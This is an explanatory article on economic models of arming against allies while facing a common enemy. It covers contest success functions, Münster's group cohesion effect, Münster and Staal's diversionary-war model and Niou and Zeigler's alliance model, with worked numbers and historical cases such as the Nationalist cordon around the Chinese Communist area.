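# Arming against Allies while Facing a Common Enemy

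## How do economists model the choice between producing and arming?

During the Second World War, the Chinese Nationalist government and the Chinese Communists were bitter rivals, but both were fighting Japan. Ballantine, a US State Department official, reported in *Memorandum by the Deputy Director of the Office of Far Eastern Affairs* (1944) that possibly more than 400,000 government troops, including some of China's best, stood in a cordon around the main Communist area. He added that the standoff tied down soldiers on both sides who might have been more useful against the Japanese.

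A group that faces a common enemy alongside its allies can divide its resources among producing goods for consumption, fighting the enemy (external effort), and insuring itself against its allies or fighting them (rivalry spending). Economists and political scientists study this choice with guns-versus-butter models, in which each party splits limited resources between producing goods and arming to take or protect them. The simplest of these models have no common enemy, only parties that can arm against one another, but they provide most of the tools needed to analyze the three-way choice.

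Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in their survey *Economics of Conflict*, credit the first model of production and appropriation to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1954, and remark that this part of his work had no discernible impact. The modern literature starts with Hirshleifer (1988), in *The analytics of continuing conflict*, who treated seizing and defending resources as a normal economic activity that rational parties pursue to the extent that it benefits them. Stergios Skaperdas extended the model to more general kinds of production in 1992, and in 1996 derived the standard formula for contests from a short list of axioms. Michelle Garfinkel contributed an early model in 1990 and later studied how groups form when there is conflict both inside and between them. According to Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, these models share the feature that the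 parties' inputs work against each other, so that one side's guns cancel the other's, whereas labour and machines in a factory combine to make more output.

### Guns, butter and the contest between them

Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, sets the model up for two countries. Country i starts with resources Rᵢ, a composite of labour, capital and land. It turns some of them into guns, Gᵢ, one for one, and the rest into butter at a rate βᵢ, which measures its productivity:

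Bᵢ = βᵢ(Rᵢ − Gᵢ)

People consume butter but get no direct benefit from guns, so neither country would make guns if property were perfectly secure. In Skaperdas's model, property is insecure because no court or police force has authority over the two countries, and either can seize the other's butter or extort it by threat. All the butter therefore forms one pool, B₁ + B₂, and what each country gets from it depends on how many guns it has relative to the other.

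The formula that turns fighting efforts into chances of winning, or into shares of the prize, is the contest success function. Most of the literature uses the ratio form:

p₁ = G₁ᵃ / (G₁ᵃ + G₂ᵃ)

Here p₁ is country 1's chance of taking the whole pool. If both countries are risk neutral, meaning they care only about the average result, p₁ can also be the share that country 1 receives in a settlement. The same math then applies to an armed peace, in which nobody fights but the countries' arms still determine how they divide the pool.

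The exponent a measures decisiveness, or how strongly a lead in fighting effort raises the chance of winning. If one side has twice as many guns as the other, its chance of winning is about 59 per cent when a = 0.5, 67 per cent when a = 1 and 80 per cent when a = 2. Each side's chance approaches one half as a approaches zero, regardless of how much either arms, while even the slightest lead makes victory almost certain as a grows without limit. Skaperdas suggests that decisiveness was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

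The main alternative is the logistic form, in which c measures how sensitive the outcome is to a lead:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp[c(G₂ − G₁)])

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the ratio and logistic forms. In the ratio form, the odds of winning depend only on the ratio of guns, so 200 against 100 gives the same odds as 2 against 1. In the logistic form, they depend only on the difference, so 101 against 100 gives the same odds as 2 against 1. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that, given suitable distributions of the random term, the ratio form follows if chance multiplies each side's guns, and the logistic form follows if chance adds to them. In the ratio form, a higher *a* means less noise.

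The choice of form affects whether mutual disarmament can last. Under the ratio form, a party with a single gun takes everything from a party with none, so mutual disarmament cannot last. Under the logistic form, an unarmed party keeps some chance of winning, and mutual disarmament can last if c and the prize are small enough. When they are larger, equally armed rivals have no stable level of arming, because the gain from one more gun is the same at every level, and if one gun is worth adding, so is the next. Garfinkel and Skaperdas say economists have used the logistic form less because several standard models have no stable solution under it.

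In both forms, a gun counts the same whichever party holds it. A weight on one side's guns can represent a defender's advantage or better technology, and a further term can allow for draws. Economists have estimated production functions many times, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions when they wrote. The value of *a* in these models is usually an assumption.

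### What two rivals do

The countries choose their guns simultaneously. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither country could gain by changing its own choice alone. At that point, each country's gain from one more gun equals its loss. The gun brings a larger share of the pool, but the country gives up butter to make it. Arming is attractive because the country bears only its own share of that loss, since the rival would have got the rest of the butter. A country that expects half the pool, for example, bears only half the loss of output that its guns cause.

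For two identical countries with resources R each, Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive

G = aR / (a + 1)

With a = 1, each country puts half of its resources into guns. The guns offset each other, so each side gets half of a pool that is half the size it could have been. Both would be better off with no guns, but neither can disarm alone, and no outside authority can enforce an agreement to disarm together.

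Two countries with unequal resources still buy the same number of guns if they are equally productive and neither is so poor that it runs out of resources. The formula holds with R as the average of their resources. With endowments of 60 and 40 and a = 1, both buy 25 guns, which is 42 per cent of the richer country's resources and 63 per cent of the poorer one's, and both end up with 25 units of butter. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side gains relatively more from fighting than from producing, so it commits a larger fraction of its resources to guns. Unequal productivity even favours the less productive country. If country 1 is four times as productive as country 2 and a = 1, country 2 buys twice as many guns and takes two thirds of the pool, because it gives up less butter for each gun.

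Unlike the basic incentive to arm, these results are fragile. Skaperdas cautions that more resources do generally bring more power if the parties dislike risk or their products complement each other.

### More than two players

Some alliances have more than two members, and the count matters a great deal. Niou and Zeigler, in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (2019), use a version that is easy to solve for any number. Total resources in the system equal 1, decisiveness is 1, and player i spends qᵢ on arms. If Q is the sum of all arms, what remains to fight over is 1 − Q, and player i's expected payoff is

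(qᵢ/Q)(1 − Q)

An increase in a rival's arms hurts player i twice: it lowers the chance of winning and it shrinks the spoils. To find the equilibrium, multiply the payoff out to qᵢ/Q − qᵢ. Player i stops arming where the derivative of this expression is zero:

(Q − qᵢ)/Q² − 1 = 0

The condition is the same for everyone, so all n players spend the same amount, Q/n. Putting that in gives

Q = (n − 1)/n

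Two players spend half of their combined resources on arms, three spend two thirds, and ten spend nine tenths. With three players, each spends 2/9 of the total on arms and can expect to end up with 1/9, compared with an average of 1/3 if nobody armed. This result requires each player to start with at least 2/9 of the total.

Total resources stay at 1 throughout, so the rise from a half to two thirds comes entirely from having three players instead of two. A player who expects a third of the pool bears only a third of the damage that arming does to it, whereas one of two players would bear half.

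### How much is actually up for grabs

Nine tenths is an absurd figure for any real partnership, and the assumption behind it is easy to find: every last unit of output goes to whoever can take it. Partners usually have some rule of division that holds, whether a treaty, a budget formula or plain custom. Münster (2004), in *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*, builds this in with a parameter γ, the insecure share. It is the fraction of what a side holds that the partners divide by force or threat. A fixed rule, in his case equal division, takes care of the other 1 − γ. With xᵢ for the resources that player i spends on arms against partners, player i's share of the group's output is

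γ · xᵢᵃ / (sum of all xⱼᵃ) + (1 − γ)/n

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021) use the same device in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, where two parties can dispute only an insecure portion of their combined output.

Münster gives each player one unit of resources and makes output equal to total productive effort raised to the power h. This h stands for returns to scale: with h = 1, doubling the effort doubles the output, and with h = 2 it quadruples it. His full model has several groups. Put all the players into one group and the equilibrium comes down to a comparison of percentages. Starting from equal arms, a 1 per cent increase in a player's own arms raises that player's share by aγ(n − 1)/n per cent. It also lowers everyone's output, by hx/(n(1 − x)) per cent, where x is the fraction of resources that each player already spends on arms. Arming stops where the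 two are equal:

x = aγ(n − 1) / (aγ(n − 1) + h)

With a, γ and h all equal to 1 this is Niou and Zeigler's (n − 1)/n again. Decisiveness and the insecure share enter only as a product, so halving either has the same effect. For constant returns (h = 1), the formula gives these fractions of all resources spent on arms:

| aγ | 2 players | 3 players | 5 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
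| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 67% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 17% | 29% | 47% |

Greater security reduces arming, but less than proportionally. Ten partners who have settled nine tenths of their affairs by rule (γ = 0.1, a = 1) still devote nearly half of their resources to arming against one another, about as much as two partners who have settled nothing. For two partners to devote only 5 per cent, aγ must be about 0.05. Higher returns to scale also restrain arming, because each unit withdrawn from production then reduces output by more. With h = 2, three players in total insecurity devote half of their resources to arms instead of two thirds.

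Münster limits a to 1 or less when part of the output is secure, so that the formula describes a true optimum for each player. Skaperdas and Vaidya report that this limit is the usual assumption in the field. It is made for mathematical convenience, and actual wars may not satisfy it.

### Three choices that decide the answer

Bringing the common enemy back in means adding a second contest, and modellers then have to settle how the two contests are connected.

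Models differ on whether the weapons used against an enemy can also be used against allies. Münster treats the two kinds of weapons as separate, so effort in the contest inside the group has no effect on the contest outside it. The two contests can also differ in how much luck affects the outcome. Niou and Zeigler treat weapons as dual-use. An ally's forces raise the alliance's chance of beating the enemy and also determine that ally's share of the spoils, so a partner who arms out of distrust also unintentionally strengthens the alliance. The Chinese cordon shows that real cases can fall in between, since the soldiers around the Communist area could have fought Japan, but only if they had been moved.

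Models also differ in whether the partners compete with each other during the outside contest or only after it. In successive contests, of the kind the economist Karl Wärneryd modelled in 1998, each member expects that a larger gain for the group will intensify competition inside it, and so fights less hard for the group. Münster points out that this reason for restraint disappears if the contests are simultaneous, since each player then takes the others' efforts as given.

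The last modelling choice is whether the prize is fixed. In all the models above, output is endogenous, meaning that the players' decisions determine how much there is to divide. In the older rent-seeking literature, which goes back to Gordon Tullock, players compete for a prize of given value v, such as a licence or a subsidy, and pay for their efforts out of pocket. A player's payoff is then pᵢv − xᵢ. In Münster's fixed-prize version, with one group and the same insecure share, the players together spend a fraction aγ(n − 1)/n of the prize.

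When aγ = 1 and h = 1, the share spent is (n − 1)/n in both the rent-seeking and conflict models. If aγ falls to 0.5, three players spend a third of a fixed prize in the rent-seeking model, but half of their resources in the conflict model, where output is endogenous. They spend a larger share in the conflict model because a party that arms instead of producing bears only part of the loss in output, which the others would have shared. A rent-seeker bears the full cost of each unit of effort. Neary (1997), in *A comparison of rent-seeking models and economic models of conflict*, likewise found that spending on redistribution tends to be relatively greater in the conflict model, where the two can be compared.

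For partners with a common enemy, the more important difference between the models is how the outside contest affects the partners' spending against each other. When output is endogenous, a fiercer outside contest draws resources out of production. This leaves less for the partners to fight over, so they spend less against each other, which is called the group cohesion effect. Münster finds that with a fixed prize, the partners spend the same amount against each other however fierce the outside contest becomes.

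## What if weapons against partners are useless against the enemy?

Fighting a partner often takes different weapons from fighting the common enemy. Münster and Staal (2011) point out in *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside* that people often fight civil wars with small arms, while a war between states may also involve aircraft carriers. When the weapons are separate, whatever a party spends on arming against its partners contributes nothing to the common effort.

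Münster circulated a model of this case in 2004 and published it in the journal *Economic Theory* in 2007. The one-group formula above is a special case of it. In the full version, n identical people form G groups of m = n/G members each (G now counts groups, not guns). Each person has one unit of resources and splits it three ways:

e + x + y = 1

Here e is production, x is rivalry spending against members of the same group, and y is external effort against the other groups. Everyone's output goes into one pool, which equals total productive effort raised to the power h. The groups contest the pool, and at the same time the members of each group contest whatever their group gets. If Y is a group's total external effort, the group's share of the pool is

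δ · Yᵇ / (sum of all groups' Yᵇ) + (1 − δ)/G

The parameter b is the decisiveness of the contest between groups, and δ is the share that is insecure between them. The groups divide the remaining 1 − δ equally by rule. Within each group, a and γ have the same roles as before.

With two groups, each is the other's enemy, and both have the same internal quarrels. Münster also solves a case with groups of unequal size, but the mechanism is easier to see when the groups are the same size.

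### Three uses for the same resources

A member's payoff is the group's share of the pool, times the member's share of what the group gets, times total output. A member who has found the best split cannot gain by moving a little from one use to another, so the last bit of resources must raise the payoff by the same percentage in all three. If everyone chooses the same split, the proportional gains from one more small unit are

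external effort: bδ(G − 1)/(ny)

rivalry: aγ(n − G)/(nx)

production: h/(ne)

Setting these equal makes y, x and e proportional to bδ(G − 1), aγ(n − G) and h. The three have to add up to 1, so we divide each by the sum of those weights:

D = aγ(n − G) + bδ(G − 1) + h

x = aγ(n − G)/D

y = bδ(G − 1)/D

e = h/D

The weight on rivalry grows with the number of partners, because n − G equals G(m − 1). The weight on external effort grows only with the number of opposing groups. The rivalry pressure, k = aγ(m − 1), is the strength of the incentive to arm against partners. With two groups, the weights on rivalry, external effort and production are 2k, bδ and h.

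With two groups of five and every parameter equal to 1, the weights are 8, 1 and 1, so each member spends 80 per cent of resources on rivalry, 10 per cent on the enemy and 10 per cent on production. Nobody wants to change this split because a little more spending brings about the same proportional gain in each use. If a member had another 0.01 to spend, putting it into rivalry would raise that member's arms from 0.80 to 0.81 and the member's share of the group's take by about 1 per cent. Putting it into external effort would raise the group's total from 0.50 to 0.51 and the group's share of the pool by about 1 per cent. Putting it into production would raise total productive effort from 1.00 to 1.01, also by 1 per cent.

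At that point, the three uses are equally good for the member but far from equal for its partners. External effort raises the payoff of all five members, while rivalry only moves output from four of them to the fifth. No member has a reason to take these effects on the others into account.

### What a fiercer enemy changes

Now suppose the members have settled nine tenths of the division by rule, so that γ = 0.1. The weights become 0.8, 1 and 1, and rivalry falls to 29 per cent. The following table compares values of δ for two groups of five, with a, b and h equal to 1.

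| γ (inside) | δ (between groups) | Rivalry | External effort | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 29% | 36% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 35% | 22% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 44% | 0% | 56% |

When δ = 0, the two groups divide the pool by a rule that both respect, so neither has any reason to arm against the other. Members then put 44 per cent of their resources into rivalry with their partners. That figure drops to 29 per cent when the whole pool is open to contest between the groups, because effort against the other group becomes more rewarding and members divert resources to it. This group cohesion effect does not require a leader, patriotism or any change in how much the members trust each other.

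The resources for external effort come from production as well as from rivalry. The ratio of rivalry to production, x/e, is aγ(n − G)/h, which doesn't depend on b or δ. In the group with γ = 0.1, the ratio is 0.8 with or without the outside contest, so about 16 of the 36 points that go to external effort come from rivalry and 20 from production. In the fully insecure group, rivalry far exceeds production, and 9 of the 10 points come from rivalry. A badly divided group therefore draws mostly on resources that it would have wasted anyway, while a fairly united one gives up mostly output.

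The exact proportion depends on the assumption that output is a power of productive effort. Münster shows that for a much wider class of production functions, a fiercer outside contest still lowers both rivalry and production. In a later model of simultaneous conflicts, from Bakshi and Dasgupta's *Identity Conflict with Cross-Border Spillovers* (2016), conflict within groups and output likewise both fall when conflict between groups rises, and vice versa.

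Nobody in the model is better off for this cohesion. With h = 1, each member's payoff equals e, which falls from 0.56 when the groups don't fight to 0.36 when they do, even though rivalry also falls by a third.

The 44 per cent figure is for a group that shares a pool with peaceful neighbours. A lone group of five with γ = 0.1 spends 29 per cent on rivalry, the same as the group at war, and keeps 71 per cent for production. A group that shares a pool gives up less by arming against partners, because half of any output lost would have gone to the neighbours. The outside contest offsets this effect. By the formulas, rivalry falls below the level of a lone group only if bδ is greater than h, which cannot happen with constant returns and b no higher than 1. The group cohesion effect in this model therefore applies when an existing outside contest becomes fiercer. It does not imply that a group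 which meets an enemy for the first time will spend less on internal rivalry than it did in isolation.

Münster also derives a reversed group cohesion effect, in which a more secure division inside the group leads to more fighting outside. Cutting γ from 1 to 0.1 raises external effort from 10 to 36 per cent. He adds that the evidence for this effect is much more doubtful than for the original one.

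Adding members to both groups increases rivalry within them and reduces external effort. If both groups grow from five members to ten, with γ still at 0.1, rivalry rises from 29 to 47 per cent of resources and external effort falls from 36 to 26 per cent. As long as aγ equals bδ, dividing the same people into different groups changes whom they fight but not the total they spend on fighting. For example, ten people in one fully insecure group spend 90 per cent of their resources on rivalry, while ten people in two such groups spend 80 per cent on rivalry and 10 per cent on fighting the other group.

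The model does not determine which members fight the enemy. Every member chooses the same rivalry spending, but only the group's total external effort matters. In the fully insecure example, each member has 0.2 left after rivalry spending. Two members could spend all of that on the enemy and a third member could spend half, while the other two only produce. All five would get the same payoff, because output goes into the common pool whoever makes it.

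### Why a fixed prize removes the effect

In Münster's version with a fixed prize v and no limit on what members can spend, each member spends

x = aγ(n − G)v/n²

y = bδ(G − 1)v/n²

Neither b nor δ appears in the formula for rivalry, because external effort cannot shrink the prize and does not draw on a limited budget. A member can respond to a fiercer enemy by spending more against it, without spending less against its partners. A binding budget would restore the trade-off between the two, even with a fixed prize. If an alliance has ample resources, it can fight the enemy while its members also arm against each other, so a threat forces a choice only if countering it takes a large share of those resources.

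These formulas do not always describe an equilibrium. Münster confirms that they do when aγ = bδ = 1 and there are two groups of two, in which case each member spends v/8 on rivalry and v/16 on the enemy. With two groups of five, the formulas have each member spend 8 per cent of the prize on rivalry and 1 per cent on the enemy, for a net payoff of 1 per cent, but a member who stops fighting the enemy and cuts rivalry to 6 per cent gets slightly more. *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2024) derives the same amounts for simultaneous contests and applies them to equal groups of two or more members, so Münster's counterexample also applies to its formulas when groups have five members.

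### When a group decides on war first

In Münster's model, each member decides alone how much to contribute to the outside contest. In practice, governments and party leaderships usually decide this for their members, who then choose how hard to work and whether to join a rebellion. Münster and Staal's 2011 model follows this order. First, each group chooses the external effort that every member must supply. Then members see both groups' choices and divide their remaining effort between production and rivalry within the group. All output is insecure, and both contests take the logistic form, in which the outcome depends only on the difference between the parties' efforts.

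The title comes from the sociologist William Sumner, who wrote in 1906 that "the exigencies of war with outsiders are what make peace inside". His claim is literally true in the model, where no internal fighting occurs in equilibrium.

The reason starts with the second stage. Under the logistic form, when partners are equally armed, one more unit of rivalry raises a member's share by the proportion a(m − 1)/m, however much rivalry there already is. If output is linear (h = 1) and total productive effort is E, one more unit of productive effort raises output by the proportion 1/E, which falls as E grows. Members therefore produce until 1/E has fallen to a(m − 1)/m, and put any remaining effort into rivalry.

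Take two groups of five again, with a = 0.25 and b = 0.2. One more unit of rivalry is worth 0.25 × 4/5 = 0.2, and one more unit of production is worth the same when E = 5. The ten members have ten units between them. If neither group fights the other, five units go into production and five into rivalry. If the groups together send two units to the front, production stays at five and rivalry falls to three, so every unit for the front comes out of rivalry.

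Up to that point, a group gives up nothing by sending effort to the front, and it gains a larger share of the pool. Each group therefore wants to send more as long as any internal fighting would remain. The groups stop when five units have gone to the front. Half of all resources then go into the war between the groups and half into production, and no internal fighting remains.

The outside contest would not have caused this war on its own. With b = 0.2, one more unit of external effort raises a group's share by one tenth. If property inside the groups were secure, all ten units would go into production, where one more unit would also be worth one tenth, so neither group would gain by starting a fight. Internal insecurity determines how much the groups fight. Raising a from 0.25 to 0.5 increases external effort from 50 to 75 per cent of all resources, while raising b from 0.2 to 0.3 changes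 nothing. The outside contest begins to determine the amount of fighting only when b exceeds 0.4.

Münster's model had the opposite implication, because in it more insecurity inside a group reduced the group's external effort. A fierce war between two disciplined groups would therefore indicate few internal quarrels under Münster's model, but could indicate severe ones under Münster and Staal's.

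Münster and Staal offer this as an explanation of diversionary wars, in which leaders fight abroad to keep order at home. Their examples include the Argentine military junta's Falklands War and the Arab conquests of the seventh century. According to the historian Hugh Kennedy, the Arab leadership had to direct the Bedouin against the Roman and Sasanian empires to avoid an implosion. The historian Geoffrey Blainey objected to the idea of diversionary war in 1973, arguing that a government could use the same resources to crush discord at home. In the model, resources that the group does not send abroad feed the discord, because members use them against each other. This answers Blainey's objection, but only for resources that end up in the members' hands.

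Peace inside the groups does little for their members. In the example, each member ends up with 0.5, half of what total peace would have given them. In an earlier version of the model by Münster and Staal (2005), also called *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside*, members first decide everything individually and at the same time, and fighting is typically all internal or all external. With the numbers above, it is all internal, but half of resources still goes into rivalry and everyone still gets 0.5. Committing to war first only shifts this waste from fighting within the groups to fighting between them. A group that did this alone would gain, but both do it, and their gains cancel.

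The complete disappearance of rivalry depends on the logistic form. Under the ratio form, mutual disarmament cannot last, so some rivalry always remains. Münster and Staal chose the logistic form because, as Hirshleifer had argued, it fits some regularities of warfare.

Giving Münster's ratio-form model the same two stages shows the difference. When the groups commit their external effort first, backward reasoning gives

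y = bδ(G − 1) / (bδ(G − 1) + h)

and members split the rest between rivalry and production in the old proportion. For two groups of five with γ = 0.1 and the other parameters at 1, external effort rises from 36 to 50 per cent and rivalry falls from 29 to 22. Production falls from 36 to 28. Deciding on war first still reduces rivalry, but does not end it, and the members are poorer than when each of them decided alone.

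### When internal fighting returns

Münster and Staal also consider groups that cannot make their members contribute, so each member chooses external effort individually in the first stage. In a wide range of cases, the outcome is the same and the peace holds.

If one member holds back resources while everyone else contributes, the second stage has more resources than production can profitably use, so some rivalry breaks out. All members, including the defector, end up equally armed, because each gains the same from a further gun. Total production is the same as it would have been without the defection. The defector produces more of it but gets no larger share of the group's take. The group also loses ground to the enemy, which leaves the defector worse off.

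This reasoning requires that the others have enough resources left to match the defector's arms. With linear output and ten people in two groups, it holds at least up to a = 1.375, where 91 per cent of all resources go to the front. Münster and Staal note that their condition can fail only if more than 80 per cent of resources go into fighting, whatever the production function. But a defector does gain if a is high enough. The partners have then sent almost everything to the front, so a member who has kept a full unit can put half of it into arms and take nearly all of the group's share.

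Internal fighting therefore returns when property within groups is very insecure and groups cannot enforce contributions. Either condition alone leaves the peace intact.

Partners sometimes fight each other during a war. In the Spanish Civil War, as Münster and Staal recount in the 2005 version, fighting between anarchists, Trotskyists and communists in Barcelona in May 1937 killed several hundred people on the side opposed to Franco. A month earlier, two wings of the Falange, the Spanish fascist party, had fought gun battles in Salamanca. The model can account for these deaths only if the camps had very little power over their own factions and almost everything was open to dispute between the factions. The ratio form doesn't need these conditions, because it always produces some internal conflict.

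### An enemy nobody chose

A theory of diversionary war is about wars that a group could have avoided. But groups often face a common enemy without having chosen the conflict, and can then decide only how hard to resist.

The proof that internal fighting disappears still works in this case. Münster and Staal suppose some internal fighting, hold the enemy's effort fixed, and show that the group would gain by sending a little more to the front. The enemy's reasons for fighting don't affect this step. Whatever the effort of an imposed enemy, a group that can commit its members' resources will send enough to the front to end its internal fighting, provided that extra effort improves its position at all.

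Their account of the size of the war carries over less well. In the example with a = 0.25, internal fighting stops once the group and its enemy have together sent five of the ten units to the front. The group's best reply is to send four units if the enemy sends one, but only one if the enemy sends four. This is not a believable picture of defence, because the group resists less the harder its enemy attacks. It happens because output is pooled, so when the enemy's people fight instead of producing, there is less for anyone to quarrel over.

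Suppose instead that the enemy contributes nothing to the pool and only threatens what the group makes for itself. With a = 0.25, the five members would have no reason to fight each other even without an enemy, because all five of their units are worth more in production. With a = 0.5, production is the better use for only the first 2.5 units, so the group sends at least the other 2.5, half of its resources, to the front, whatever the enemy spends. In this version, internal insecurity sets a minimum defence effort, and a sufficiently dangerous enemy can raise the effort above it.

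That floor depends on external effort having no cost to the group. In the 2005 version, Münster and Staal consider b = 0, where external fighting has no influence on the division. Internal peace is then one equilibrium among others, some of which involve internal fighting, and any positive b, however small, removes the others. A group would spend half its resources on a nearly useless war because it would otherwise waste them on internal fighting. If fighting the enemy had even a modest cost that internal fighting did not, a very small b would no longer be enough to rule out internal fighting.

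An imposed enemy can also help with enforcement. *Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews models in which a threat from nature, an individual or a group increases cooperation. In some of these models, this happens because the threat makes each player's effort more critical. In *Threat of sabotage as a driver of collective action* (De Jaegher, 2022), the adversary's best response is to sabotage whoever contributes least. This makes slacking worse for the slacker, which can keep everyone's effort high. If the members' efforts are complementary enough, the members are better off with the adversary than without it.

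This depends on the enemy being able to pick its target. According to *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2016), an intelligent attacker affects defenders differently from a natural threat only if the defenders move first, where the attacker can see them, and the attacker cannot commit to striking at random. These results concern contributions to a joint effort. They give a reason partners might not free-ride against an imposed enemy, but a partner with the means can contribute fully to the front and still keep a reserve against its allies.

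China's war with Japan is a hard case for the idea that an imposed enemy brings internal peace. Japan began its takeover of Manchuria in September 1931. Dasgupta and Gupta recount that the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek told his general there not to respond militarily, and for six years gave priority to defeating the Communists. The two parties agreed to a truce for the duration of the war only in 1937. Münster and Staal's main result assumes a common authority that can fix the war effort for both sides, and the Nationalists and Communists had none. The truce also didn't free all of their forces for the front, since the government still had a cordon around the Communist area in 1944.

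## What if the same weapons serve against both enemy and partner?

When Iraq went to war with Iran in 1980, Saudi Arabia and its smaller neighbours financed Iraq, although it had long-standing claims to Gulf territory. They also hedged against Iraq by forming the Gulf Cooperation Council and aligning more closely with the United States. In 1990 Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait. Niou and Zeigler cite this as a case of partners who share an enemy but also have good reason to fear one another. Iraq could use its soldiers and tanks against Kuwait as well as Iran, which made them dual-use weapons.

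When the same weapons work against both enemy and partner, allies who arm because they distrust each other also strengthen the alliance against the enemy. Niou and Zeigler's model can be used to calculate the added strength and its cost.

### Two allies, one enemy and a chance of collapse

Allies i and j face a third player, B. Their resources wᵢ, wⱼ and w_B add up to 1, and all three choose their arms at the same time. Q_A stands for the allies' combined arms, q_B for the enemy's, and Q for the total. With probability θ the alliance collapses and all three players fight one another. Everyone knows θ when arming, but nobody knows yet whether the alliance will hold. Ally i's expected payoff is

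(1 − θ) · (Q_A/Q) · [wᵢ − qᵢ + (qᵢ/Q_A)(w_B − q_B)] + θ · (qᵢ/Q)(1 − Q)

The part multiplied by 1 − θ covers the case where the alliance holds. The alliance then beats the enemy with probability Q_A/Q. If it wins, ally i keeps its own unspent resources, wᵢ − qᵢ, and takes a share of the enemy's, w_B − q_B, equal to its share of the alliance's arms. If the alliance loses, i gets nothing.

The part multiplied by θ is the payoff from Niou and Zeigler's fight without allies, where the prize now includes the former partner's output.

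An extra gun for j therefore both helps and harms i. If the alliance holds, the gun makes i more likely to keep its own output, though it also reduces i's share of the spoils. If the alliance collapses, j can use the gun against i. With three equal players, the protection outweighs the threat when θ is below one quarter. Above that, each ally would prefer its partner to have fewer guns.

The enemy's payoff is (q_B/Q)(1 − Q) whether or not the alliance holds. The enemy stops arming where one more gun would add nothing to this, which gives

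Q_A = Q²

The alliance's chance of success, Q_A/Q, is then equal to Q, the fraction of all resources that the three players spend on arms. Each ally has a similar condition for its own arms. Adding the two conditions together and substituting for the enemy's arms gives

Q = (1 + K)/3, where K = w_B + θ(1 − w_B)

K is the share of all resources that an ally can expect to be open to capture. If the alliance holds, only the enemy's resources are open to capture (w_B), and if it collapses, everyone's are (1). K is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities. The arms on each side follow:

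Q_A = (1 + K)²/9

q_B = (1 + K)(2 − K)/9

These formulas apply as long as no player would need to spend more than it has.

### What fear adds to the allies' arms

Suppose that each player starts with one third of the total. The formulas then give these results:

| θ | Arms, each ally (% of own resources) | Arms, enemy (% of own resources) | Alliance's chance | Payoff, each ally | Payoff, enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
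| 0 | 30% | 74% | 44% | 0.1235 | 0.309 |
| 0.25 | 38% | 75% | 50% | 0.1250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 74% | 56% | 0.1235 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0.1111 | 0.111 |

If the allies trust each other completely, each puts 30 per cent of its resources into arms. If they think the alliance is as likely to collapse as to hold, each puts in 46 per cent. The difference, about 17 points before rounding, is what each ally adds to protect itself against the other. Every gun serves against both enemy and partner, so an observer could not measure this addition by counting guns alone. The observer would also need to know how much the same allies would have put into arms if they had trusted each other.

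By the two-player formula, a single country with both allies' resources would spend a quarter of the world's total resources on arms, or 37.5 per cent of its own. Allies who trust each other spend less than this, and allies whose alliance has an even chance of collapsing spend more. A little under half of the extra arming caused by the risk of collapse therefore brings the alliance up to the level a united side would choose, and the rest goes beyond it.

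Even the 30 per cent includes some competition between the partners, because a better-armed ally takes more of the spoils when θ = 0. If they split the spoils equally, each would spend about 26 per cent.

### Why fear cures free-riding

Allies that trust each other spend less on arms than a united side would, because each can rely on the other's weapons. In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson made famous the problem that a member of a group pays the full cost of its contribution but shares the benefit with everyone else. Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, explains that an ally contributes less both because it will get only part of the prize and because it can rely on its partner's effort.

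The effect can be strong enough to make an alliance pointless. Boudreau and Sanders, in *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*, start with three equal contestants for a fixed prize, each of whom wins a third of the time. If two of them ally, agree to split the prize equally, and pay one unit for each unit of effort, their combined chance of winning falls from two thirds to one third, and they are no better off. The outsider's payoff rises from 1/9 of the prize to 4/9.

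Fear changes this calculation because a partner's guns no longer substitute for one's own. j's guns protect i's output whether or not i has armed, but only while the alliance holds. If it collapses, i has only the guns it bought itself, and if it saved money by relying on j, it is poorly armed against both j and the enemy. Nobody has to monitor or punish a free-rider, since it would suffer directly from a collapse.

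Boudreau and Sanders propose restoring allies' effort without relying on fear, by having them agree to divide the prize in proportion to their contributions. With a fixed prize, this works by recreating the original three-way contest. An ally's chance of being on the winning side multiplied by its share of the prize equals its share of total effort, which is also the share it could expect if it fought alone. The gain from allying in their model comes instead from allies lowering each other's costs, as when air support protects ground troops and the troops identify targets for the aircraft.

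### When the weaker ally pays more

Olson also observed that small members of a group tend to exploit the large ones. According to the studies that Boudreau and Sanders review, NATO's larger economies did spend a higher share of their output on defence in the early 1960s. Niou and Zeigler show that rivalry can reverse this pattern. In their example the stronger ally has 0.46 of all resources, the weaker ally 0.29 and the enemy 0.25. Their formulas give the following:

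| θ | Arms, stronger ally (% of own resources) | Arms, weaker ally (% of own resources) | Payoff, stronger ally | Payoff, weaker ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1% | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| 1/3 | 33% | 33% | 0.153 | 0.097 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 45% | 0.150 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 48% | 77% | 0.111 | 0.111 |

With full trust, the weaker ally hardly arms. The stronger one has much more output to lose to the enemy, so it buys enough arms for both. As θ rises, the weaker ally has to consider facing its partner alone, and at θ = 0.5 it spends 45 per cent of its resources on arms. The stronger ally then spends slightly less than under full trust because it can rely on its partner's arms, which Niou and Zeigler call reverse free-riding.

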